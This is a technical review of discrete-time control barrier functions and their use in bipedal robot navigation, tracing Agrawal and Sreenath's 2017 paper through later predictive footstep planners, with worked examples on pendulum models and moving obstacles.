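# Discrete control barrier functions for bipedal robot navigation: Agrawal and Sreenath's 2017 paper and the predictive controllers built on it

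## Background: safe sets, barrier functions and walking robots

Control engineers use control barrier functions (CBFs) to keep a machine, such as a car or a walking robot, within a region of safe operation while it performs another task. A CBF measures the machine's safety margin, and the controller limits how fast that margin may shrink so that it never drops below zero. Researchers first developed the method in continuous time, where the controller corrects its commands so often that differential equations describe the result well.

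Ayush Agrawal and Koushil Sreenath extended barrier functions to systems that move in discrete steps. In *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (Agrawal and Sreenath, 2017), they set out to define a barrier condition in discrete time and use it to steer a high-dimensional two-legged robot through an environment with moving obstacles. Both were then in mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. Sreenath had already worked on walking robots. A profile from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, lists Sreenath's 2011 doctorate from Michigan and work on the bipedal robot MABEL. Sreenath later moved to Berkeley, and Agrawal became a doctoral student in Sreenath's group there.

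### Safe sets and the barrier condition

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that determine what the system will do next without outside interference. For a slow wheeled robot, the position may be enough, but the state of a heavier one must also include its velocity. The input, written u, is what the controller can choose, such as a velocity or a set of motor torques.

Suppose the robot must stay out of a circle of radius r around a pillar. Write p for the robot's position, c for the pillar's centre, and let

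h(x) = ‖p − c‖² − r².

This function is positive outside the circle, zero on its edge and negative inside. The safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) define safety as forward invariance of the safe set in *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey that Sreenath co-wrote.

In the 1940s, Nagumo proved a condition for checking invariance without following every possible trajectory. For a system without inputs, the set is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state on its edge, where h = 0, provided the gradient of h does not vanish there. Early versions for systems with inputs required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which is far stricter than necessary. Under that requirement, a robot that had backed off to three metres from the pillar could never again come closer than that.

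The modern condition, which the survey traces to work by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada in 2014 and later refinements, relaxes this in proportion to the margin:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the pillar h is large, and the robot may give up margin quickly. Close to it the allowance shrinks, and at the edge it is zero, which is Nagumo's condition again. With the simplest choice, α(h) = ah for some constant a > 0, the argument takes one line. The worst the controller may do is let h fall at the rate −ah, and a quantity falling at that rate follows a decaying exponential, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at). A positive margin can shrink towards zero but cannot get there in finite time.

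Suppose the pillar has a radius of 1 m, a is 1 per second, and the robot chooses its velocity directly. At 2 m from the centre, h is 3 and the condition lets the robot approach at up to 0.75 m/s. The limit falls to just under 0.1 m/s at 1.1 m and to zero at 1 m. Circling the pillar doesn't change h, so the condition never restricts it. Raising a to 4 per second would raise the limit at 2 m to 3 m/s. The robot would in theory be just as safe, but it would brake later and harder.

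The same inequality also helps the robot recover after it has left the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot slightly inside the circle, h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the condition requires h to rise. Ames and colleagues emphasise that this is useful in practice, because the controller then drives the system back to the safe set.

For h to count as a control barrier function, some permitted input must satisfy the inequality at every state in the region of interest. Suppose a robot is heading for the pillar at 2 m/s, half a metre from its edge, and can brake at only 1 m/s². It needs two metres to stop, so it will hit the pillar even though it is still outside the circle. An h based on position alone is therefore a poor choice for such a robot, and the designer has to find a smaller safe set that excludes states from which a collision is unavoidable. One construction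 in the survey fixes an evasive manoeuvre in advance, such as braking or swerving, and sets h(x) to the smallest margin that would occur during the manoeuvre if it started from x. The theorem's guarantee depends on the choice of h, and finding a suitable one is a large part of the work for complicated machines.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) distinguishes "zeroing" barrier functions like h, which vanish at the edge of the safe set, from "reciprocal" ones, which grow without bound there. Both can establish forward invariance, but Ames and colleagues usually prefer the zeroing kind because it still has a meaning outside the set.

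### From an inequality to a controller

The practical appeal of the condition comes from a piece of luck in the equations of motion. Most robots fit the control-affine form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

in which f and g may be badly nonlinear in the state but the input enters only once, multiplied by g(x). By the chain rule,

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u.

The controller measures x before it chooses u, so everything in that expression except u is a known number, and the barrier condition becomes a linear inequality in u (strictly an affine one, because of the constant term). Geometrically, the inequality divides the space of possible inputs with a plane and allows only the inputs on one side.

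A controller can now choose the permitted input closest to its preferred command k(x) by minimising ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to the barrier inequality. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and computers can solve small ones fast enough to do so at every control update. With a single barrier and no limits on u, the solution has an explicit formula. In the pillar example, the program leaves a safe command unchanged; otherwise it reduces the part of the velocity that points at the pillar and keeps the rest.

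All of this depends on the derivative of h. Over a step of finite length, the controller must instead evaluate h at the next state. The curvature of h then affects the constraint, so the discrete problem is in general no longer a quadratic program.

The goal can enter the same optimisation through a control Lyapunov function (CLF), a function V that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The controller is designed to reduce V, typically by requiring dV/dt ≤ −λV for some λ > 0. In terms the survey borrows from computer science, the barrier function handles safety, which means that bad things do not happen, and the Lyapunov function handles liveness, which means that good things eventually do. Since dV/dt is also linear in u, both requirements fit into one quadratic program.

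The Lyapunov and barrier conditions can conflict. The standard program therefore adds a slack variable δ to the Lyapunov condition, which becomes dV/dt ≤ −λV + δ, and adds a heavy penalty pδ² to the cost. The barrier condition has no slack variable, so when the two conflict, the controller gives up progress towards the goal to keep the safety margin.

Suppose the pillar stands exactly between the robot and its goal, V is the squared distance to the goal, and the cost otherwise penalises only the size of the velocity. The robot walks up to the edge of the circle and stops there, safe but stuck. Every input that would reduce V at that instant also reduces h, and a sidestep brings no immediate gain. The quadratic program covers only the present instant, so it cannot account for a detour that would reduce V two seconds later.

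For legged robots, this condition fails to constrain the input u when u is a torque and h depends only on position, because dh/dt then contains velocities but no torque. The torque first appears in the second derivative, which means that h has relative degree two. Exponential control barrier functions handle this by defining B = dh/dt + β₁h and requiring dB/dt + β₂B ≥ 0, where β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. This inequality does contain the torque, and it keeps B nonnegative if B starts nonnegative. Since B ≥ 0 is the original barrier condition on h, h stays nonnegative too. The starting state must therefore satisfy B ≥ 0 as well as h ≥ 0, and a foot or robot already moving quickly toward the boundary may have h > 0 but B < 0.

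### Why walking is both continuous and discrete

A walking robot is usually modelled as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with instantaneous jumps in state. Grizzle and Chevallereau (2017) describe this model in *Virtual Constraints and Hybrid Zero Dynamics for Realizing Underactuated Bipedal Locomotion*. During the swing phase, one foot acts as a pivot and the state follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. When the swing foot reaches ground height while moving downwards, the model treats the collision as instantaneous and resets the state by a rule x⁺ = Δ(x⁻). The joint angles do not change at impact, but the velocities jump. The rule also swaps the labels of the two legs, since the foot that was swinging now carries the robot. A step runs from one double support, when both feet are on the ground, to the next and contains a single impact.

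A guarantee based on derivatives doesn't cover the jumps, because a bound on dh/dt applies only between impacts. An impact doesn't change h if h depends only on joint positions, but the B of an exponential barrier contains a velocity, so an impact can give it the wrong sign. Impacts can also increase a Lyapunov function V, so the walking controllers that Ames and colleagues describe have to shrink V during the swing faster than impacts can expand it.

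Many bipeds are also underactuated, meaning they have fewer motors than independent ways of moving. If a robot has point feet, or its foot has begun to roll about an edge, no motor acts at the contact with the ground, so the robot tips about that contact much like a pole. It controls where its body goes mainly by where it places its next foot.

That suggests recording the state once per step rather than continuously, always at the same event, such as the moment just before impact. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Data-Driven Predictive Control for Robust and Reactive Exoskeleton Locomotion Synthesis*, write the resulting step-to-step model as x(k+1) = P(x(k)), where k counts footsteps and P, the Poincaré return map, combines a whole swing and an impact, including the velocity jump, into one function. A steady gait is then a state that P maps to itself, and the gait is stable if that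 fixed point is stable.

Xiong and Ames (2021), in *3D Underactuated Bipedal Walking via H-LIP based Gait Synthesis and Stepping Stabilization*, make the step size the input to this map. The exact map for a three-dimensional robot is hard to obtain, so they approximate it with a simple pendulum model and treat the mismatch as a bounded disturbance. Their controller worked on the physical biped Cassie. Li and colleagues point out that such reduced models only suit certain robots, such as those with light legs, and that planning footsteps separately from the motion within each step can cause instability in demanding tasks. Still, the approach turns walking into an ordinary discrete-time control problem with a few state variables and one decision per footfall. A barrier condition for that problem cannot use the derivative dh/dt, because the state is defined only at discrete steps k.

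### Stepping stones: barriers within a single step

Before the discrete work, Sreenath and colleagues had used continuous-time barriers on a problem where misplacing a foot by a few centimetres can make the robot fall. In *3D Dynamic Walking on Stepping Stones with Control Barrier Functions* (2016), Nguyen, Hereid and colleagues simulated the humanoid DURUS crossing randomly placed footholds. SRI International built DURUS to study efficient walking. The model of the robot has 23 degrees of freedom: 15 motorised joints, two passive springs at the ankles, and six for the position and orientation of the body.

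When the swing foot lands, the step length must lie between l_min and l_max. This condition applies only at landing, but a barrier function requires one that the controller can enforce throughout the swing. The swing foot is therefore kept inside a large circle, centred at ground level behind the standing foot, that cuts the ground ahead at l_max. It is also kept outside a second circle, centred below the ground, that passes through the standing foot and the point l_min. A foot moving forward that comes down between the two arcs can land only on the stone. Two more circles constrain step width in the same way.

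Each circle yields a position constraint of relative degree two, which the controller enforces with an exponential barrier. The quadratic program combines four barriers, a relaxed Lyapunov condition for tracking a precomputed gait, and limits on the motor torques. The torque limits can leave the program without a solution. To make this less likely, the program may adjust the barrier's decay rate, which widens the choice of inputs while still enforcing the constraint.

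DURUS walked at 0.6 m/s in simulation, with a tolerance of ±2.5 cm around each target. Its nominal gait had steps 36.6 cm long and 23.3 cm wide. The controller handled targets from 22 to 50 cm when only the length varied, and from 12 to 33 cm when only the width varied. When both varied at random, the ranges narrowed to 24–47 cm for length and 20–33 cm for width. Outside these ranges, the immediate problem was tracking the gait rather than the barriers. A very long or short step left the robot in a posture so far from the nominal gait that the controller could not track the next step.

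Having only one gait to return to was therefore a serious restriction. Nguyen, Da and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Walking on Stepping Stones with Gait Library and Control Barrier Functions*, gave a planar model of the robot MARLO a library of five gaits. At the start of each step, the controller interpolated a gait from the library to suit the distance to the next stone, while the barriers corrected the foot's path. In simulation, the robot handled random steps of 10 to 100 cm with a precision of 2 cm. With the library alone, it failed almost every time, mostly because the foot scuffed the ground or the robot exceeded the friction limits when the step length changed abruptly.

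In *Dynamic Walking on Randomly-Varying Discrete Terrain with One-step Preview*, Nguyen, Agrawal, Sreenath and colleagues (2017) got better results than the earlier method without using barrier functions. They observed that the quadratic program in the MARLO controller was not guaranteed to have a solution. They built a gait library indexed by the previous step length as well as the next one, so that each gait began from roughly the robot's current posture. Planning the transition this way removed much of the need for the last-moment corrections that the earlier controller relied on. In hardware tests, the robot ATRIAS crossed stones 23 to 78 cm apart at an average of 0.6 m/s. The team still saw a use for barrier functions as an extra layer that would seldom have to act.

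In all three studies, the terrain determines the footholds. The controller receives the position of the next stone and has a fraction of a second to place a foot on it. When a robot crosses a room full of moving people, the controller must choose each foothold. A step that lands exactly on target can still put the robot on course to hit someone three steps later. Circles around the swing foot cannot prevent this because they constrain the foot and not the robot's path. The controller has to maintain the distance between the robot and the obstacle by choosing where to step.

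## The discrete barrier condition and the optimisation problem it creates

A discrete barrier condition compares the value of h at one step with its value at the next, instead of using the derivative. The abstract by Agrawal and Sreenath describes two such formulations, each modelled on a continuous-time barrier function. The continuous-time controller solves a quadratic program, but the discrete one must solve a nonlinear program, in which the constraints may be curved functions of the input. According to the abstract, this reduces under certain conditions to a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP), in which the objective and the constraints are at most quadratic. This report's account of the 2017 paper draws on its abstract and on later papers that restate its method, not on its full text.

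In *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019) attribute a reciprocal barrier function to the 2017 paper and object that such a function cannot describe a system that has reached the edge of the safe set or left it. Keeping a reciprocal function such as B = 1/h finite confines a continuously moving robot to the safe set, but a robot that moves in discrete steps can jump from h = 2 to h = −1, taking B from 0.5 to −1 without B ever becoming large. The designer must therefore also require h > 0 at the next state.

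The other formulation is of the zeroing kind and uses h directly. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, call it exponential and trace it to a definition and a proposition in the 2017 paper. Most later work builds on this formulation.

### The condition and its proof

Write xₖ for the state at step k, uₖ for the input, and f for the model that predicts the next state, so that xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ). The exponential version requires

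h(xₖ₊₁) − h(xₖ) ≥ −γ h(xₖ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The decay rate γ is the largest share of the safety margin that the system may lose in one step. Adding h(xₖ) to both sides gives

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(xₖ).

Invariance follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in the safe set, so that h(x₀) ≥ 0, and the controller satisfies the condition at every step. If h(xₖ) ≥ 0, then (1 − γ) h(xₖ) ≥ 0 because 1 − γ is not negative, and the condition gives h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ 0. Since h(x₀) ≥ 0, h is nonnegative at every later step. Applying the inequality repeatedly also gives h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏ h(x₀), a discrete counterpart of the decaying exponential in continuous time.

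With h = 2 and γ = 0.4, the margin must be at least 1.2 after one step and at least 0.72 after two. The controller recalculates these bounds from the actual state, so if the robot keeps its full margin of 2 on the first step, the bound for the second is 1.2 again.

In continuous time the constant a can be any positive number, but γ cannot exceed 1. With γ = 1.5, a robot at h = 2 could move to h = −1 and still satisfy the inequality. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact correspondence between the continuous and discrete conditions. For the condition dh/dt ≥ −ah and steps of length T, γ = 1 − e^(−aT), which is always below 1. With a = 1 per second and steps of half a second, γ ≈ 0.39, close to the value in the example.

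The condition must also hold throughout the safe set. Nagumo's theorem concerns only the set's boundary, which a discrete system can jump over, so Ahmadi and colleagues do not use the theorem in their proof.

Researchers disagree about whether γ is needed. In *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions with Application to Lane Keeping*, Cavorsi, Khajenejad and colleagues (2020) require only that h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ 0, which is the case γ = 1. This is enough to keep the system safe, and it permits every input that a smaller γ would, and usually more. They regard the γ term as a holdover from the continuous-time condition, where it extends a requirement on the boundary of the safe set to its interior.

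Ahmadi and colleagues claimed that a condition of the stricter kind, in which the system may never lose its whole margin in one step, is both necessary and sufficient for invariance. In *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions with Application to Driving Safety*, the published version of the 2020 work, Khajenejad, Cavorsi and colleagues reply that the necessity proof covers only states on the edge of the safe set. A simple example supports them. If a system moves from every safe state straight to h = 0 and stays there, its safe set is invariant, yet it loses its whole margin in one step.

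So γ < 1 is a design choice that makes the robot slow down earlier and recover gradually. From h = −1, γ = 0.4 requires h to reach at least −0.6 on the next step and −0.36 on the one after, while γ = 1 requires it to reach at least 0 in a single step, which may be physically impossible. Cavorsi and colleagues concede that the term may also help when the model is slightly wrong.

### The DCLF-DCBF program

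The controller also has to reach a goal. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, restate the 2017 controller, which they call DCLF-DCBF, as a program that the robot solves afresh at each step. With the letters changed slightly to match the notation used above, it reads:

minimise over uₖ and δ: uₖᵀ W(xₖ) uₖ + w δ²

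subject to:

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) + λ V(xₖ) ≤ δ

h(xₖ₊₁) − h(xₖ) + γ h(xₖ) ≥ 0

uₖ ∈ U

The first term of the objective penalises large inputs through a positive definite matrix W. The second penalises the slack variable δ ≥ 0 with a positive weight w. The first constraint is the discrete Lyapunov condition. With δ = 0, it requires V to shrink by at least a fraction λ at each step, where 0 < λ ≤ 1. A positive δ can let V grow. The barrier condition has no slack, as in the continuous-time program. The last constraint restricts the input to what the motors can deliver.

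For example, suppose a robot on a line starts 2 m from a wall and its goal is 1 m beyond the wall. Its distance from the wall is x, and the input moves it directly, so xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ. The example uses h = x, V = (x + 1)², γ = 0.4, λ = 0.6 and W = w = 1. On the first step, the barrier condition keeps the robot at least 1.2 m from the wall, which limits its move to −0.8 m. Without slack, the Lyapunov condition would require V to fall from 9 to 3.6, which takes a move of about −1.1 m. The two conditions conflict, and the solution is to move exactly −0.8 m and accept δ = 1.24. On the next step the robot moves to 0.72 m, and it keeps approaching the wall without reaching it.

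If the program has a solution at every step and the robot starts with h(x₀) ≥ 0, the induction above applies and the safe set is invariant. As in continuous time, the program covers only the immediate future, and the remedy is to plan over several steps.

### Where convexity is lost

An optimisation problem is convex if its objective is convex and its permitted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two permitted inputs is also permitted. Any local minimum of a convex problem is also a global one, and solvers can find it reliably. A nonconvex problem may have several local minima with different objective values.

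The continuous-time barrier condition uses only the gradient of h at the current state, whereas the discrete condition involves h itself at the next state. Even with dynamics affine in the input, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) + g(xₖ)uₖ, the constraint becomes

h(f(xₖ) + g(xₖ)uₖ) ≥ (1 − γ) h(xₖ).

The unknown uₖ is now inside h, so the constraint inherits the curvature of h. If h is quadratic, h(x) = xᵀQx + qᵀx + c, then substituting the next state and writing f and g for their values at xₖ gives

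uₖᵀ(gᵀQg)uₖ + (2gᵀQf + gᵀq)ᵀuₖ + h(f) − (1 − γ)h(xₖ) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint on the input, so with a quadratic objective the problem is a QCQP. Whether it is convex depends on the sign of Q. To keep a robot inside a circle, the designer uses h = r² − ‖p − c‖², the negative of the pillar's h. The quadratic term is then negative, and the permitted next positions form a disc, which is convex. To keep the robot outside a circle, the quadratic term is positive, and the permitted next positions are everything except a disc, a non-convex set.

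The pillar of radius 1 m is again centred at the origin, and the robot is at (−2, 0) and chooses its displacement directly. Here h = 3, and with γ = 0.4 the next position must satisfy h ≥ 1.8, so the robot must stay at least 1.67 m from the centre. It may step diagonally left to (−1.5, 1) or diagonally right to (−1.5, −1), both about 1.8 m from the centre. Averaging the two moves gives (−1.5, 0), which is too close. Passing on the left and on the right are therefore separate options, and a solver that starts from one may never find the other.

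Later papers disagree about which special case the 2017 paper used to keep the problem manageable. Cavorsi and colleagues say it focused on linear systems with linear barrier functions. In *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025) say it used linear systems with convex quadratic barrier functions. The abstract's mention of a QCQP fits either account, because the quadratic constraint can come from V even when the barrier condition is linear, as in the wall example.

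### Finding a permitted input

The induction assumes that the controller finds a permitted input at every step. There may be none, for example when the robot is already moving too fast to brake before the pillar. A γ near 1 makes this more likely because it lets the robot keep its speed until it is close to the pillar.

One way to ensure that some input satisfies the barrier condition is to build h from the smallest margin during an evasive manoeuvre. Squires and colleagues describe a discrete version of this continuous-time method. The original calculation already includes the steps that remain after the first, so their smallest margin cannot be lower than the original one. The manoeuvre therefore always satisfies the barrier condition, provided the motors can carry it out.

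For a fixed-wing aircraft, Squires and colleagues use a manoeuvre that holds speed constant and raises the nose. They prove that, under stated assumptions, it stays within the thrust and load limits. They then use barrier functions to override unsafe commands from learned controllers in simulated aircraft and car tasks, with no safety violations. Even an override that did not try to stay close to the preferred command performed competitively, so these tasks did not require solving the nonconvex problem exactly.

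Cavorsi and colleagues instead restrict h so that the problem becomes a quadratic program again. They divide the state into a part x₁ that the current input cannot affect until a later step, such as position, and a part x₂ that it affects immediately, such as velocity. They then require

h(x) = μ(x₁)ᵀx₂ + η(x₁),

where μ and η may be any nonlinear functions. When the controller chooses uₖ, the next value of x₁ is already settled, so μ and η at the next step are known and h(xₖ₊₁) is affine in uₖ. A barrier of this kind can be as nonlinear in position as the designer likes, as long as it is affine in velocity. It cannot depend on position alone, because the input would then disappear from the constraint.

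This structure often comes from an approximation in which the next position depends on the current velocity but not on the acceleration during the step. It also leaves open the choice of passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Cavorsi and colleagues encode this choice for a car with binary variables, which produces a mixed-integer program. Such programs are harder to solve than a quadratic program, though standard solvers can handle them.

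Usevitch and colleagues keep the obstacle but simplify the constraint at each step. Their controller finds the point on the obstacle nearest to the robot and draws a line there, perpendicular to the direction from that point to the robot and usually offset by a small buffer. The next position must lie on the robot's side of the line, at a distance that satisfies the barrier condition. This constraint is linear in position, so with affine dynamics the controller again solves a quadratic program. It draws a new line at the next step, which lets the robot move around the obstacle.

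For the robot at (−2, 0), the line without a buffer is the vertical line through (−1, 0). The robot is 1 m from this line, so with γ = 0.4 its next step must end at least 0.6 m from it. Both diagonal steps in the earlier example end 0.5 m from the line, so they are now forbidden even though they were safe. The method makes the problem convex but rules out some safe moves. It also doesn't guarantee that a permitted input always exists, which must be proved separately for each system.

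In a simulation with four obstacles of different shapes, Usevitch and colleagues measured an average of 0.060 seconds per step, compared with 2.543 seconds for a nonconvex solver, and the two methods produced similar paths. The simulated controller was meant to act every 0.01 seconds, so the faster method was still too slow for real time on their laptop. Finding the nearest points took nearly all of that time, though the nearest point on a circle has an explicit formula. Solving the quadratic program took about a millisecond.

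### When the model is wrong

The controller checks h at a predicted state, and the prediction may be wrong. At h = 2 with γ = 0.4, the predicted margin is at least 1.2, so an error that lowers h by less than 1.2 still leaves it positive at the next step. This protection disappears near the edge, because (1 − γ)h goes to zero with h.

If the disturbance has a known maximum size, the designer can add a fixed buffer to the required margin. Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate*, set this buffer to the most that the disturbance could subtract from h. If h changes by at most 3 per metre and a disturbance can push the robot by at most 0.1 m, the buffer is 0.3, and the predicted margin in the example must be at least 1.5 instead of 1.2. Their method also covers unknown constants in the model, such as a friction coefficient. An estimator narrows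 the range of possible values as data arrive, and the controller uses a smaller safe set to allow for the remaining error.

A fixed buffer cannot cover disturbances with no maximum, such as Gaussian noise. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, note that unbounded noise will eventually push a system out of any bounded set with probability 1, because a large enough disturbance will come sooner or later. They therefore limit the probability of leaving within K steps. Suppose h never exceeds M and the barrier condition holds on average over the noise, so that the expected value of h(xₖ₊₁) is at least (1 − γ)h(xₖ). The simplest case of their bound is then

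probability of leaving within K steps ≤ 1 − (h(x₀)/M)(1 − γ)ᴷ.

For a system that starts at the maximum margin and runs for 50 steps, γ = 0.001 limits the probability to about 5%. With γ = 0.4, the bound is almost 100% and therefore useless. This is a stronger reason to keep γ below 1 than any in the deterministic case, although a small γ also makes the condition harder to satisfy.

The controller must also calculate the expected margin correctly. If h is concave, as it is for staying inside a circle, the expected margin is no larger than the margin at the expected state, and noise generally makes it smaller. A controller that checks only the expected state therefore generally overestimates the expected margin. Cosner and colleagues correct for this error. In one of their tests, a simulated four-legged robot walks along a narrow path, and the noise represents the difference between a simple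 model and the full dynamics.

### Between steps

Even with a perfect model, the proof covers only the moments when the controller evaluates h. Suppose the robot stands 1.05 m from the centre of the pillar and moves 0.8 m in a straight line to another point 1.05 m from the centre. The margin is the same at both ends, so the move satisfies the condition for every γ. But halfway along, the robot is only 0.97 m from the centre and has hit the pillar.

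Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, close this gap by adding a positive constant to the right-hand side of the condition. To avoid confusion with the slack variable, call it ε:

h(xₖ₊₁) − h(xₖ) ≥ −γ h(xₖ) + ε.

Let G be the largest possible size of the gradient of h, S the greatest speed at which the state can change, and T the time between steps. Over one interval, h can change by at most GST. The condition ensures that h ≥ ε at the end of the interval, so if ε is at least GST, h is never negative during it.

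The size of the buffer ε depends on the sampling interval T. Within 2 m of the pillar's centre the gradient of h is at most 4, so a robot that moves at up to 1 m/s needs ε = 4T. If it updates its command every 0.01 seconds, ε is 0.04, which corresponds to a clearance of 2 cm from the pillar. If it updates only every half second, about as often as a walking robot takes a step, ε is 2 and the clearance grows to 73 cm. Tan and colleagues designed the method for controllers with short sampling intervals, where the buffer is small.

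The lines that Usevitch and colleagues draw solve this problem with less computation when the robot moves straight from its current position to the next. Both positions lie on the safe side of the same line, so the robot cannot touch the obstacle between them. A walking robot's body sways and follows a curved path between footfalls, so it would need an additional margin.

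## Choosing footsteps that avoid obstacles

Agrawal and Sreenath applied the discrete condition to a high-dimensional biped, modelled in three dimensions, among moving obstacles, which make the safety constraint vary with time. According to Teng, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Safety-Aware Informative Motion Planning for Legged Robots*, the 2017 planner looked one step ahead and acted through an existing steering controller for a walking gait, keeping the robot on its path and outside the obstacles with as little steering as possible. The planner solved a quadratic program for obstacles with straight boundaries and a QCQP for elliptical ones. That may explain why one later paper describes the method as using linear barriers and another describes it as using quadratic ones.

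Several later planners choose the foothold itself, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### A pendulum model of one step

The linear inverted pendulum replaces the robot with a single mass on a massless leg. The mass stays at a constant height H, the ankle applies no torque, and the landing of a foot doesn't change the mass's velocity. Write p for the forward position of the mass, v for its velocity and f for the position of the standing foot. Then

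dv/dt = (g/H)(p − f),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The body accelerates away from the foot, so it slows down while it is behind the foot and speeds up once it has passed over it.

Peng, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Safe Bipedal Robot Navigation using Linear Discrete Control Barrier Functions*, solve this equation over a step of fixed duration T to obtain a step-to-step model. Let dₖ = fₖ − pₖ be the distance at which the foot lands ahead of the body, and let β = √(g/H). Their map is then

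pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + (sinh(βT)/β) vₖ − (cosh(βT) − 1) dₖ

vₖ₊₁ = cosh(βT) vₖ − β sinh(βT) dₖ

The same equations describe sideways motion. With H = 1 m and T = 0.4 s, the values Peng and colleagues use, the forward map becomes

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + 0.513vₖ − 0.893dₖ

vₖ₊₁ = 1.893vₖ − 5.034dₖ

A robot moving at 0.6 m/s that lands its foot 10.6 cm ahead of its body advances 21 cm and is again moving at 0.6 m/s at the next footfall. If it lands the foot about 11 cm farther forward, at 22 cm, it advances only 11 cm and almost stops.

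### A worked footstep

The following example applies the discrete barrier condition to the pendulum. It is an illustration and not the 2017 controller.

The robot is 2 m from the centre of the pillar, which has a radius of 1 m, and is walking straight towards it at 0.6 m/s. In steady walking the sideways sway brings the body back to the same line at every footfall, so only the forward direction matters. The margin h is the squared distance from the centre minus 1, so it is currently 3. Peng and colleagues set γ to 0.3, which means the margin must be at least 2.1 at the next footfall. The robot must therefore stay at least 1.76 m from the centre, so it can advance up to 24 cm. An ordinary 21 cm step leaves a margin of 2.19 and satisfies the condition.

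Now replace the pillar with an obstacle of the same size that moves towards the robot at 0.3 m/s. It covers 12 cm during the step, so h itself changes between footfalls. Narkhede, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *A Sequential MPC Approach to Reactive Planning for Bipedal Robots*, handle this with a time-varying version of the condition, which they build on the 2017 paper:

hₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) hₖ(xₖ).

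The right-hand side uses the obstacle's present position, and the left-hand side uses its predicted position at the next footfall. The induction proof for stationary obstacles also applies here without changes.

The ordinary step now fails because it would leave the robot 1.67 m from the obstacle's new centre, with a margin of 1.78, below the required 2.1. To keep the required margin, the robot can advance at most 12 cm, so its foot must land at least 21 cm ahead of its body. A controller that treated the obstacle as stationary would have accepted the ordinary step.

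Unlike a pillar, an approaching obstacle reduces h even when the robot stands still, so it can also force the robot to move. With γ = 0.3 and an obstacle approaching at 0.3 m/s, a stationary robot has to start backing away when the obstacle's centre is about 1.45 m away.

The condition limits the body's future position but not its speed. Landing the foot 40 cm ahead would easily satisfy it, but the map predicts that the robot would then be moving backwards at 0.88 m/s. Planners therefore add limits on speed and on how far the leg can reach. Peng and colleagues limit the reach to about 17 cm in each direction. With that limit, no foothold straight ahead satisfies the condition in the moving-obstacle example, so the robot should have started braking a step earlier.

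Narkhede and colleagues found that planning further ahead helped with this kind of problem. They tested their planner on the pendulum in 600 random maps, each with 30 to 60 stationary obstacles. When it planned two steps ahead, it failed to find a solution in 8% of the maps, but with three or four steps it always found a path.

### Predicting where the obstacle will be

The time-varying condition is only as reliable as the prediction of the obstacle's position. Narkhede and colleagues assume that the obstacle's motion is available to the planner in advance. In their main test, they simulated Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit crossing a 10 m by 10 m area with ten stationary obstacles and one moving obstacle, which had a radius of 0.5 m and travelled at 0.3 m/s. Digit reached its goal without a collision.

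The team then repeated the run 30 times, applying random 0.1-second pushes of up to 50 N in each direction to the torso. Digit completed the task in 29 of the runs. These results support the method for slow obstacles with known paths, but a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 56 cm during a 0.4-second step and may turn or stop before it ends.

A fixed step duration is also a problem when obstacles move fast. Wang and Hubicki (2025), in *Dynamic Bipedal MPC with Foot-level Obstacle Avoidance and Adjustable Step Timing*, point out that a robot standing on one leg can only fall away from that leg. If an obstacle approaches from the side of the swinging foot, the robot cannot move away until that foot lands.

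Wang and Hubicki's planner shortens the next step by 0.1 seconds whenever the planned foothold is too far from its preferred position. It also considers the obstacle's velocity when choosing which way to dodge. Instead of using barrier functions, the planner restricts the robot to one side of a line and allows violations with a penalty, so it does not guarantee that the robot stays in the safe set. Wang and Hubicki did, however, test their controller on a physical Digit as well as in simulation. Adjustable timing would complicate the barrier approach because the step duration T appears inside the hyperbolic functions of the map, so the next state would no longer be linear in the planner's decisions.

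### Reaching a quadratic program

With a fixed step time the pendulum map is linear, but the planning problem still has two sources of nonlinearity, the curvature of h and the robot's heading θ. A biped can walk forwards faster than sideways, so its speed limits are defined relative to its body. Its forward speed is vₓ cos θ + vᵧ sin θ, where vₓ and vᵧ are its velocities along fixed world axes. If the planner chooses the heading and the footholds together, this expression multiplies unknown velocities by the cosine and sine of an unknown heading.

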